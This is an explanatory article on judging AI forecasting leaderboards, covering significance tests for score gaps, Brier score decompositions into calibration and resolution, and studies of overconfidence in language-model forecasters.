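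Two averages can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If both have the same standard error s, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s, but an unpaired test at the 5% level requires a gap of only 2.77s. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to requiring a p-value below 0.006. Checking for overlap also ignores pairing, which usually makes the test more sensitive.

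The intervals for GreeneiBot2 and mmBot overlap by two points, but an unpaired test of the difference gives p = 0.04. None of the other 44 pairs among the ten bots reaches the 5% level in the same test, and one significant result in 45 is no more than chance would produce. Holm's method, which corrects for multiple comparisons, would require a p-value below about 0.001 for the largest gap. A paired test might give a p-value that low if the two bots' scores were strongly correlated, but the correlation can't be calculated from the published averages and intervals.

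Among the models that Metaculus runs on its fixed prompt, GPT-5.1 came first and its successor, GPT-5.2, came third, 2.7 points behind. An unpaired test gives p = 0.33, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-5.2 forecasts worse.

### Upgrades that changed little

Li, Li and Cong tested model upgrades in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). They drew 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six models only the wording of each question, with no search and no market price. Their main comparisons use the questions that resolved after June 2025. For each pair of models, they calculated the average paired difference in Brier score, with a bootstrap interval. A negative difference means the second model was better.

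| Comparison | Questions | Change in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | +0.004 | −0.004 to 0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | +0.009 | 0.001 to 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | −0.003 | −0.011 to 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | 1,152 | +0.004 | −0.005 to 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to 32B | 1,502 | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |

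The larger Qwen model was clearly better than the smaller one. None of the four comparisons between Claude models showed a significant gain from the newer version or the more expensive tier, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The two Opus models' separate intervals, 0.173 to 0.193 and 0.181 to 0.203, overlap by more than half their width, but the overlap is again misleading because the interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

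Opus's apparent decline may be noise. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which is not significant after Holm's correction for five comparisons. About 60% of the decline also comes from questions on geopolitics, politics and finance, which make up only 7% of the sample. Events in these subjects often affect one another, but the bootstrap treats the questions as independent.

The absence of a gain is more convincing, because over a thousand questions are enough to rule out a large one. The interval for the Sonnet upgrade excludes any improvement greater than 0.004, whereas all four Claude models beat a constant forecast of the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. Sonnet 4.6 showed no gain even though it may have seen some of the outcomes in training. About 480 of its 1,152 questions resolved after Sonnet 4.5's training cutoff but before that of Sonnet 4.6.

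Li and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that better reasoning doesn't produce better forecasters at the frontier. They compared four models from one developer, several generations old by December 2026, and gave them nothing to read. Metaculus's bots do research before they forecast, and over roughly the same period the best of them closed most of the gap with professionals. Both findings can be true, because one upgrade may add too little to detect while a year of new models, better search and more competition adds a lot.

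### Studies that count every pair

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested all 253 pairs among its evaluators, which were 19 language models, a crowd of 346 managers and three investors with MBA training. The evaluators predicted which of 30 live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each model judged every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Each evaluator's score was the correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual one.

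The models' 870 judgements all concern the same 30 outcomes, so they are not independent. Csaszar and colleagues correctly resampled projects rather than judgements, and found that 96 of the 253 pairs of evaluators (38%) differed significantly at the 10% level. They do not mention correcting for the number of tests. If all the evaluators were equally good, about 25 pairs would still differ significantly by chance.

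Most of the pairs that passed matched a strong evaluator with a weak one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.74, and clearly beat the crowd's 0.19 (p = 0.001). Its lead of 0.03 over GPT-5 could easily be chance (p = 0.69). Even its lead of 0.29 over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, and that test compared the best of 19 models with the best of three investors, both picked after the results were known.

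In a repeat with 26 new projects, the models' performance rankings had a correlation of about 0.54 with those from the first sample. GPT-5 variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well both times, so the ranking is somewhat informative, but many of the exact positions changed.

In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to a different skill, writing efficient code. They ran correct programs by 13 models in seven programming languages. For each problem in each language, they compared two models' programs at a time and recorded which was faster, used less energy or needed less memory. From these comparisons they estimated a strength for each model, such that a model's chance of beating another equals its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths (a Bradley–Terry model). They resampled whole problems, because programs for one problem in different languages are related,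 and applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to all 78 pairs of models.

| Measure | Pairs separated, 99 LeetCode problems | Pairs separated, 10 heavier benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 42 of 78 (54%) | 21 of 78 (27%) |
| Peak memory | 0 of 78 | 5 of 78 (6%) |

On the heavier problems, treating programs in different languages as independent would have raised the number of pairs separated on running time from 21 to 33. More than a third of those 33 differences would have come from ignoring the dependence.

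Rua and colleagues call a model a tied leader if no other model is significantly better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are the only tied leaders in running time on the LeetCode problems. The heavier problems have eight tied leaders. One is GPT-5.4 mini, which solved only 24 of the 70 tasks and has an estimated 31% chance of winning a duel. Two models with higher chances, 44% and 45%, are not tied leaders. GPT-5.4 mini is one because it has too little data for a test to exclude it.

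### Reading the Metaculus Cup

AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and bots that no AI had won before. The Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and in the previous contest humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

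With so few questions, a worse forecaster often finishes ahead. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier examples, the chance that the worse of two forecasters has the better average is:

| True gap in Brier score | 50 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 36% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.010 | 24% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.020 | 8% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

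A forecaster that is truly worse by 0.010 beats its rival in a 50-question contest about one time in four. Actual contests have many entrants, so the best one is even less likely to win.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), published before the contest ended, gives the standings on 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and a bot was fifth with 533. (De Neufville works with Preseen.) If two entrants' scores differ from question to question about as much as those of the two teams in Metaculus's spring tournament, the difference between their totals over fifty questions would have a standard error of about 128 points. The leader was 40 points ahead of second place, well under one standard error, and 128 points ahead of fifth, about one standard error. This is a rough guide, because the Cup's scoring differs in detail and individuals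 probably vary more than teams.

The bots' first and second places are weak evidence that the best AI systems are better than the best people, or that AI overtook people between spring and summer. If ten bots and ten humans were equally good and their scores were independent, bots would take both top places nearly a quarter of the time. The result fits the more precise evidence from the team tournaments, where the best bots were close to the professionals in both 2026 seasons. The same result would have been surprising in 2025, when every professional finished above every bot.

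### Why there is no single noise rate

The share of differences that are statistically significant depends on the size of the true gaps between models, the number of questions and which pairs the analyst counts. PerfArena shows the effect of gap size. On the same 99 problems, it found significant differences between more than half the pairs of models in running time but none in memory use, where every model won between 49% and 51% of its duels.

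The choice of pairs can matter even more. Imagine 20 forecasters whose true Brier scores are evenly spaced, each 0.002 worse than the one above, with the usual standard deviation of 0.10 for the score differences. An uncorrected paired test at the 5% level would find the following shares of pairs significantly different, on average:

| Independent questions | All 190 pairs | The 19 pairs of neighbours |
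|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 10% |

With 200 questions, one could correctly report that about half of the differences on this leaderboard are indistinguishable from noise, or that 94% of them are, even though every forecaster in the example really differs from every other. When a difference fails the test, the forecaster with the better average is still more likely than not to be the better one.

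The real studies follow the same pattern. Across all pairs of models, between about a quarter and a half differ significantly in forecasting start-up success or in the speed of code. Hardly any do near the top. This holds for Metaculus's ten best bots, the leading models in the start-up study, the Claude upgrades after correction, the top three entries on SWE-bench Verified, and the four AI systems that the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish from superforecasters. These studies are not a random sample of leaderboards, so the proportions are only a rough guide to other leaderboards. But readers should treat a one-place lead near the top, on a few hundred questions or fewer, as unproven unless the publisher reports a paired test. Gaps between distant places, or between systems a year apart, are much more likely to be real.

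## Splitting a score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The Murphy decomposition measures calibration and resolution separately, so it can tell apart forecasters whose average scores are nearly equal. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the developer of BLF) published it in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

### Where the three terms come from

The derivation starts by grouping the questions by the forecaster's stated probability. In each group, f is the stated probability, c is the share of events that happened, and w is the group's share of all the questions. The base rate r is the share of events that happened across all the questions.

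1. Within a group, a share c of the forecasts score (1 − f)² and the rest score f². The group's average is c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f², which equals (f − c)² + c(1 − c).
2. The weighted average of (f − c)² over all the groups is the miscalibration.
3. The weighted average of c(1 − c) is r − Σwc². The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so Σwc² = r² + Σw(c − r)². This leaves r(1 − r) − Σw(c − r)².

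The three terms are therefore

Miscalibration = Σw(f − c)²

Resolution = Σw(c − r)²

Uncertainty = r(1 − r)

Miscalibration is zero when every stated probability matches the observed frequency. Resolution is zero when events happen equally often whatever the forecaster says, and it grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. Resolution is subtracted because it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

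Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simpler way to read the terms, by comparing the scores of three forecasts: the original, a recalibrated forecast that replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the recalibrated forecast replaces the original. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the constant one. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

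### A better score with a worse fault

Models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and 30% of the events happen. Each model gives one probability to 500 of the questions and a different probability to the other 500, but the two models may split the questions differently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast | says 20%, happens 20% | says 0%, happens 10% |
| Higher forecast | says 40%, happens 40% | says 70%, happens 50% |
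| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.025 |
| Resolution | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Brier score after perfect recalibration | 0.200 | 0.170 |

Model B has the better score, although the events it gave a 0% chance happened one time in ten, or fifty times in all. A user who skips a precaution whenever the forecast is 0% would do better with A, whose lower forecast is 20%. On the log score, any one of those fifty events would give B an infinite penalty.

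Model B still separates likely events from unlikely ones better than A does. The events happened in 10% and 50% of the questions in B's two groups, compared with 20% and 40% in A's. Replacing B's 0% forecasts with 10% and its 70% forecasts with 50% would lower its Brier score to 0.170. Recalibration cannot improve A's score, so A would need better information. A developer can see what to improve in each model from the decomposition, but not from the total scores, which are close.

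The figure of 0.170 comes from the same outcomes that revealed the fault, so it is a best case. In practice, a developer would have to learn the correction from past questions and hope the same pattern holds for new ones.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it cancels out of score differences when forecasters answer the same questions, but not when they answer different ones. If 5% of events happen, someone who says 5% every time has no resolution but gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than either model's score above.

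Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor choice of constant, because nobody knows it exactly in advance and a simple rule may do better. He analysed 27 years of temperature forecasts for the European summer, using an extension of the Brier score to numerical forecasts. When he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous summer, uncertainty fell from 0.215 to 0.179 and resolution from 0.079 to 0.043. The forecasts he was evaluating stayed the same, so almost half of their apparent resolution could have been obtained from the previous summer's temperature alone.

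### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. Points for a calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal. Miscalibration is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. B's two points are at (0%, 10%) and (70%, 50%), so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, a shape that overconfidence typically produces.

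Real forecasters rarely use only two probabilities. If a model gives 61.3% on one question and 62.0% on another, too few questions share either probability to measure how often those events happen. Analysts usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the fraction of events in that bin that happened.

The result can depend heavily on the bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The same forecasts produced drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins. Siegert found a similar problem with yearly forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the one before. Five bins gave a miscalibration of 0.022, but a smooth curve fitted to the same forecasts gave 0.010.

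Binning also makes Murphy's decomposition slightly inexact, because the formula then uses each bin's average forecast instead of the original forecasts. Siegert's version uses score differences, so its terms always add up exactly to the original score.

Small samples create a more serious problem. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the frequency in a bin differs from the stated probability by chance, and because the differences are squared, they all count as miscalibration. In a bin of n questions with a true probability c, the expected squared error is c(1 − c)/n. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers 200 questions, with 20 in each of ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The expected estimate of miscalibration is then 0.008, although the true value is zero. That is almost as large as the gap of 0.010 between two forecasters in the earlier examples. With 1,000 questions,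 the expected estimate falls to 0.002.

Chance inflates the estimated resolution by nearly as much as the estimated miscalibration, because random differences between bins look like an ability to tell events apart. Narrower bins make both errors worse. If every question has its own bin, each bin's observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration, and any forecaster appears to have perfect resolution, equal to the uncertainty.

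### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often report the expected calibration error instead, which uses the absolute gap between forecast and frequency:

Expected calibration error = Σw|f − c|

The expected calibration error is 0 for Model A and 0.15 for Model B, so B's stated probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average. The measure is easy to understand but has the same faults as binned miscalibration. The calibrated forecaster with 200 questions in ten bins would have an expected calibration error of about 0.07. A reader who saw that number without a margin of error might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was off by seven points.

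Analysts can also choose bins that give a favourable answer. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2022 review's warning that the choice of bins is fairly arbitrary and allows an analyst to "fudge results", deliberately or not.

Expected calibration error also ignores resolution. Someone who says 30% on all 1,000 questions gets a perfect 0, which is better than Model B's 0.15, even though B has the better Brier score (0.195 against 0.210). A developer who trained a model only to reduce this error could succeed by making its forecasts uninformative. The measure is useful for describing miscalibration alongside a proper score, but not for ranking forecasters.

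### Letting the data choose the bins

The CORP method, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan introduced in their 2020 paper, removes the choice of bins. It makes one assumption, that events should not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. It then finds the recalibrated probabilities that fit the outcomes best without ever falling, a technique called isotonic regression. The calculation, known as pooling adjacent violators, is simple enough to do by hand:

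1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and write down each outcome as 0 or 1.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two into a group and give both their average.
3. Keep merging neighbouring groups, weighting each by its size, until the values never fall.

Here it is for eight forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | After the first merges | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
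| 10% | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 20% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 35% | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 70% | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 80% | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome for the 10% forecast is higher than the outcome for the 20% forecast, so the method merges them into a group with a value of 1/2. The outcome for the 35% forecast is lower than 1/2, so it joins the group and lowers the value to 1/3. The 70% and 80% forecasts merge in the same way. Their average of 1/2 is lower than the outcome of 1 for the 50% forecast, so that forecast joins them. The final groups act as bins whose boundaries are determined by the data.

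The average Brier score is 0.245 for the original forecasts, 0.167 for the recalibrated ones and 0.250 for a constant forecast of 50%. Miscalibration is therefore 0.245 − 0.167 = 0.078, resolution is 0.250 − 0.167 = 0.083, and uncertainty is 0.250.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that these parts always combine to give the exact score and are never negative. When observed frequencies already rise with the stated probabilities, as they do for Models A and B, the parts equal those in Murphy's decomposition. In simulations, their method estimated the true reliability curve more accurately than every binning rule they tried, at all sample sizes.

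CORP does not remove the upward bias in small samples. In the example, the recalibrated value of 100% for the highest forecast rests on one event, which is too little evidence that such forecasts always come true. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, stress that the method describes past forecasts. Anyone who wants to predict with the recalibrated probabilities has to test them on separate data.

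A consistency band shows how much miscalibration chance alone would produce. To draw one, an analyst simulates outcomes many times as if every stated probability were correct, recalculates the curve each time, and shades the area that contains, for example, 90% of the results at each point. Parts of the real curve outside the band are hard to explain by chance. The standard calculation assumes the questions are independent, so the band is too narrow when many questions depend on the same event.

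The Niamey forecasts show why the parts are worth reporting. Uncertainty was 0.244.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Score if perfectly recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| European model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

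The raw forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the world's leading weather models, did worse here than stating the base rate every day. When they gave a chance of rain between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time. Their resolution was still the second best of the four. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also about a third of the resolution. With only 86 days of data, some of these differences may be due to chance.

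### Other scores, and many forecasters at once

Siegert's three-forecast interpretation works for any score because it only subtracts averages. With CORP, the parts are never negative under any proper score, and the same recalibrated probabilities are best for every such score. When the score is accuracy, miscalibration is the share of questions on which recalibration moves the forecast from the wrong side of 50% to the correct side, minus the share on which it does the reverse.

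The size of the parts can depend dramatically on the score. In their 2023 paper, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compare forecasts of whether a solar flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration (Brier) | Resolution (Brier) | Log score | Miscalibration (log) | Resolution (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite | infinite | 0.085 |
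| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 | 0.101 | 0.128 |

The Korean forecasts look well calibrated on the Brier score, but their miscalibration is infinite on the log score because at least one forecast assigned zero probability to an event that happened. Neither result is wrong. Users act at different probability thresholds, and Murphy diagrams compare forecasters at each one.

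On both scores the Dublin forecasts had the higher resolution, so recalibration would put them ahead. That advantage is invisible in the Brier ranking.

For a leaderboard with dozens of models, one chart can show each model as a point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and resolution on the vertical axis. Models towards the top left are better, and models on the same diagonal line have the same total score. Loveday and colleagues used such charts for Australian thunderstorm forecasts and added a 95% interval for each part of the score. They calculated the intervals by resampling whole blocks of neighbouring places and days, because nearby thunderstorms are related. A forecasting leaderboard could resample groups of related questions in the same way.

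### Testing one part at a time

Intervals for each model do not show whether two models differ, for the same reason that overlapping error bars on total scores do not. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, provide a paired test for each part. They recalibrate by fitting a straight line to the outcomes:

Recalibrated forecast = α + β × stated probability

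A calibrated forecaster has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. For B, the best line is 0.10 + 0.57 × stated probability, which turns 0% into 10% and 70% into 50%. A slope below 1 pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle.

To compare resolution, the analyst recalibrates both forecasters and runs a Diebold–Mariano test on the new scores. The constant forecast's score is the same for both, so it cancels. To compare miscalibration, the analyst calculates how much recalibration improves each forecaster's score on each question and tests whether the two average improvements differ. Fitting the recalibration lines uses up some of the data, but Dimitriadis and Puke prove that this adds no noise to the comparison in large samples, as long as the parts being compared are not zero.

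If both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, the usual normal approximation fails, because estimated miscalibration can be above zero by chance but never below it. The test therefore reports a difference in calibration only if the paired comparison is significant and at least one forecaster is significantly miscalibrated when tested alone. Each individual test uses half the usual significance level, because there are two chances to find miscalibration. The test for resolution works the same way, and these requirements make both tests conservative.

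Models A and B show what a test on the total can miss. If the 1,000 questions are independent, the results are:

| Comparison | Size of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.005 in B's favour | at most 0.6 |
| Miscalibration | 0.025 in A's favour | 5.3 |
| Resolution | 0.030 in B's favour | at least 4.5 |

The first and last rows depend on how much the two models' groups of questions overlap. The total score gives no evidence that the models differ, but they clearly differ in both calibration and resolution. These two differences almost cancel in the total, so no realistic number of extra questions would make it as informative as its parts.

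Testing a part separately can also help when differences between the parts don't cancel out. If two forecasters are equally calibrated and differ only in resolution, random variation in their miscalibration still adds noise to the total score. Dimitriadis and Puke simulated such cases with 500 forecasts, 5,000 times for each setting. When only one part differed, the test for that part detected the difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test on the total. For forecasts of averages, which include yes/no probabilities, the tests of individual parts had a false-alarm rate at or below the intended 10%.

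### Inflation and share prices

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the tests to two surveys that forecast US inflation a year ahead, one of professional forecasters and one of ordinary consumers. Over 154 quarters, from 1982 to 2020, the professionals had a lower average squared error, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.284). Calibration was similar, but resolution differed significantly (p = 0.037), and the consumers' forecasts showed no significant resolution.

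Professionals plausibly know more about inflation than consumers do, which the total score did not show. But the evidence is moderate. An analyst who tests the total and both parts has three chances to find a difference, so Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.017. The test on resolution is most convincing when the analyst has chosen it in advance. The data also leave out the post-pandemic surge in inflation.

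The second application is forecasting how much share prices will fluctuate, using 3,617 trading days of S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, while the simpler GARCH model uses only daily returns. The first two rows use a standard score for forecasts of variance. The other three rows concern "value at risk", which here means the loss that the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. They include a method that estimates this value from the past 250 days.

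| Forecast | Score (lower is better) | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | p-value for perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 | 0.001 |
| Variance, GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 | 0.991 |
| Value at risk, HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 | 0.003 |
| Value at risk, GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 | 0.006 |
| Value at risk, past 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 | 0.321 |

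A test of calibration alone rejects the best forecasts in both groups and passes the worst. For variance, HAR's miscalibration worsens its score by 0.034, but its extra resolution improves it by 0.781. For value at risk, only the 250-day method passes, although it scores significantly worse than both models. It reacts slowly when a crisis begins because most of its 250 days are still calm.

This matters to banks because regulators check risk models mainly by how often losses exceed the forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that such rules may favour uninformative models. They also point out that calibration is easy for forecasts that hardly change and much harder for those that vary a lot from day to day. An AI model whose forecasts always stay close to the base rate would have the same advantage in a calibration test.

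HAR's poor calibration still matters. Losses exceeded its 1% threshold on 2.3% of days, more than twice as often as they should have. A bank that used HAR's forecasts without correcting them would hold too little capital.

### What a straight line can miss

Linear recalibration assumes that the observed frequency rises in a straight line with the stated probability. This assumption holds exactly for a calibrated forecaster, and Dimitriadis and Puke found no evidence against it in their applications. If the assumption is false, the test measures only the miscalibration that a straight line can remove.

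For example, a forecaster says 10%, 50% and 90% equally often, and the events happen 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. The true miscalibration is 0.0133, all from the 50% forecasts. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1 and lowers every forecast by about 7 points. That improves the Brier score by only 0.0044, so the linear method detects a third of the miscalibration and understates the forecaster's resolution by the remaining 0.0089. A model that is well calibrated in the middle but overconfident near 0% and 100% could also look better calibrated than it is. Adding the square or cube of the stated probability to the regression can detect some of these patterns.

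A line may also produce recalibrated "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. The Brier score can still handle them, but the log score cannot.

Isotonic regression avoids these problems, but it fits noise more easily, and statisticians have not worked out how its estimated parts behave in large samples of related forecasts. It is sensible to use CORP to look at the shape of the curve and, if the curve is roughly straight, the linear method to test differences.

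### Bias, information and noise

A different decomposition asks why a forecaster has poor calibration or resolution. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, imagine that all the evidence about an event adds up to a hidden number Z*, which follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster sees only some of the evidence, may misread it, and arrives at its own number Z. The model then defines

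Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

Information = covariance of Z and Z*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Bias makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect prediction. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. The forecaster does not correct for its own bias or noise, so its stated probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

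Satopää and colleagues explain the idea with a fair coin. Someone tosses it twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is really 25%. Adding Murphy's terms shows how the two decompositions differ:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | always 25% | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased: thinks heads has a 60% chance | always 36% | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0 |
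| Informed: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Informed but noisy: sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and thinks they are the two that count | 0% or 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

The last two forecasters have the same useful information and differ only in noise. In Murphy's terms, the noise raises miscalibration and cuts resolution by two thirds. Low resolution therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster lacks useful information, because the forecaster may be mixing that information with irrelevant material.

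The models also classify overconfidence differently. Murphy's miscalibration term covers every gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, including overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues use "bias" only for forecasts that are systematically too high or too low, which shift the reliability curve down or up. They attribute overconfidence to noise, which pushes forecasts too far from the base rate and flattens the curve. A forecaster with little "bias" in this sense can therefore still be overconfident.

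The model compares two groups of forecasters and estimates how much bias, noise and information each contribute to the difference in their Brier scores. The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information there is, so the method changes the three one at a time in all six possible orders and averages the results. Satopää and colleagues applied it to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. On 140 questions, a month before the outcome was known, untrained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08. By the model's estimate, about half of the improvement came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information.

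Those shares depend on the model being right. They add up to the improvement the model predicts, which can differ from the observed improvement. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which applied the method to language models trained with different scores as rewards, found that the two differed by about one to two percent of the untrained model's Brier score. Of these language models, the one rewarded with the Brier score gained most from information and little from reduced noise, while the one rewarded with the log score had a comparatively large reduction in noise.

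Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term may absorb systematic errors that the model omits, although their checks on simulated data make this less likely. Their method also separates noise from information by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their noise. If the noisy coin forecaster learned that one of its two tosses was irrelevant but not which, it would say 50% after seeing two heads, 25% after one head and one tail, and 0% after two tails. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and the model could not distinguish it from a noise-free forecaster with less information.

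## What the decompositions show about overconfidence in AI forecasters

Stronger AI forecasters tend to have better calibration and resolution than weaker ones, and most of their advantage comes from resolution. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 yes/no questions about events in late 2025 and look up the outcomes in January. Five models gave probabilities after reading web research that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had gathered in October. About 29% of the events happened, so the uncertainty term was 0.207.

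| Forecaster | Research by | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.153 |

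The best and worst scores are 0.045 apart, and resolution accounts for about 0.031 of that. The one exception to the pattern is GPT-5 Mini, which was better calibrated than GPT-5 by 0.003, a difference with no published margin of error.

Much of the miscalibration in the table comes from a lean towards "yes" rather than from overconfidence. All five models' average forecasts were above the base rate, at between 37% and 42%. Miscalibration is always at least the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, which is 0.006 for an average of 37% and 0.016 for one of 42%. A lean towards "yes" makes a forecast of 80% too confident and a forecast of 20% not confident enough. Distinguishing this lean from overconfidence requires the reliability curve as well as the total miscalibration.

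Bosse and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra research on 500 of the questions, in the form of forecasts on related subquestions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but resolution also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, so the whole gain came from calibration. Perfect recalibration would have lowered the Brier score to 0.115 without the extra research, but only to 0.124 with it. The miscalibration and resolution estimates are noisy. The forecasts made without the extra research had a miscalibration of 0.013 on the full set of questions and 0.026 on these 500, a random third of the set.

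### The Kalshi study

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reached a much bleaker conclusion. Nel asked five models 300 Kalshi questions, all about events after their training data ended. The models could not search, and the prompt told them to be calibrated. Nel reported that all five were overconfident and that four scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. The first finding holds up, but the second probably arose because the models interpreted the prompt differently than Nel intended.

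The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its answer instead. A "no" with 90% confidence was therefore scored as a 90% forecast of "yes". When the event does not happen, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, whereas the intended 10% forecast would have scored 0.01.

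| Model | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" under 50% | Reported Brier score | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
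| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

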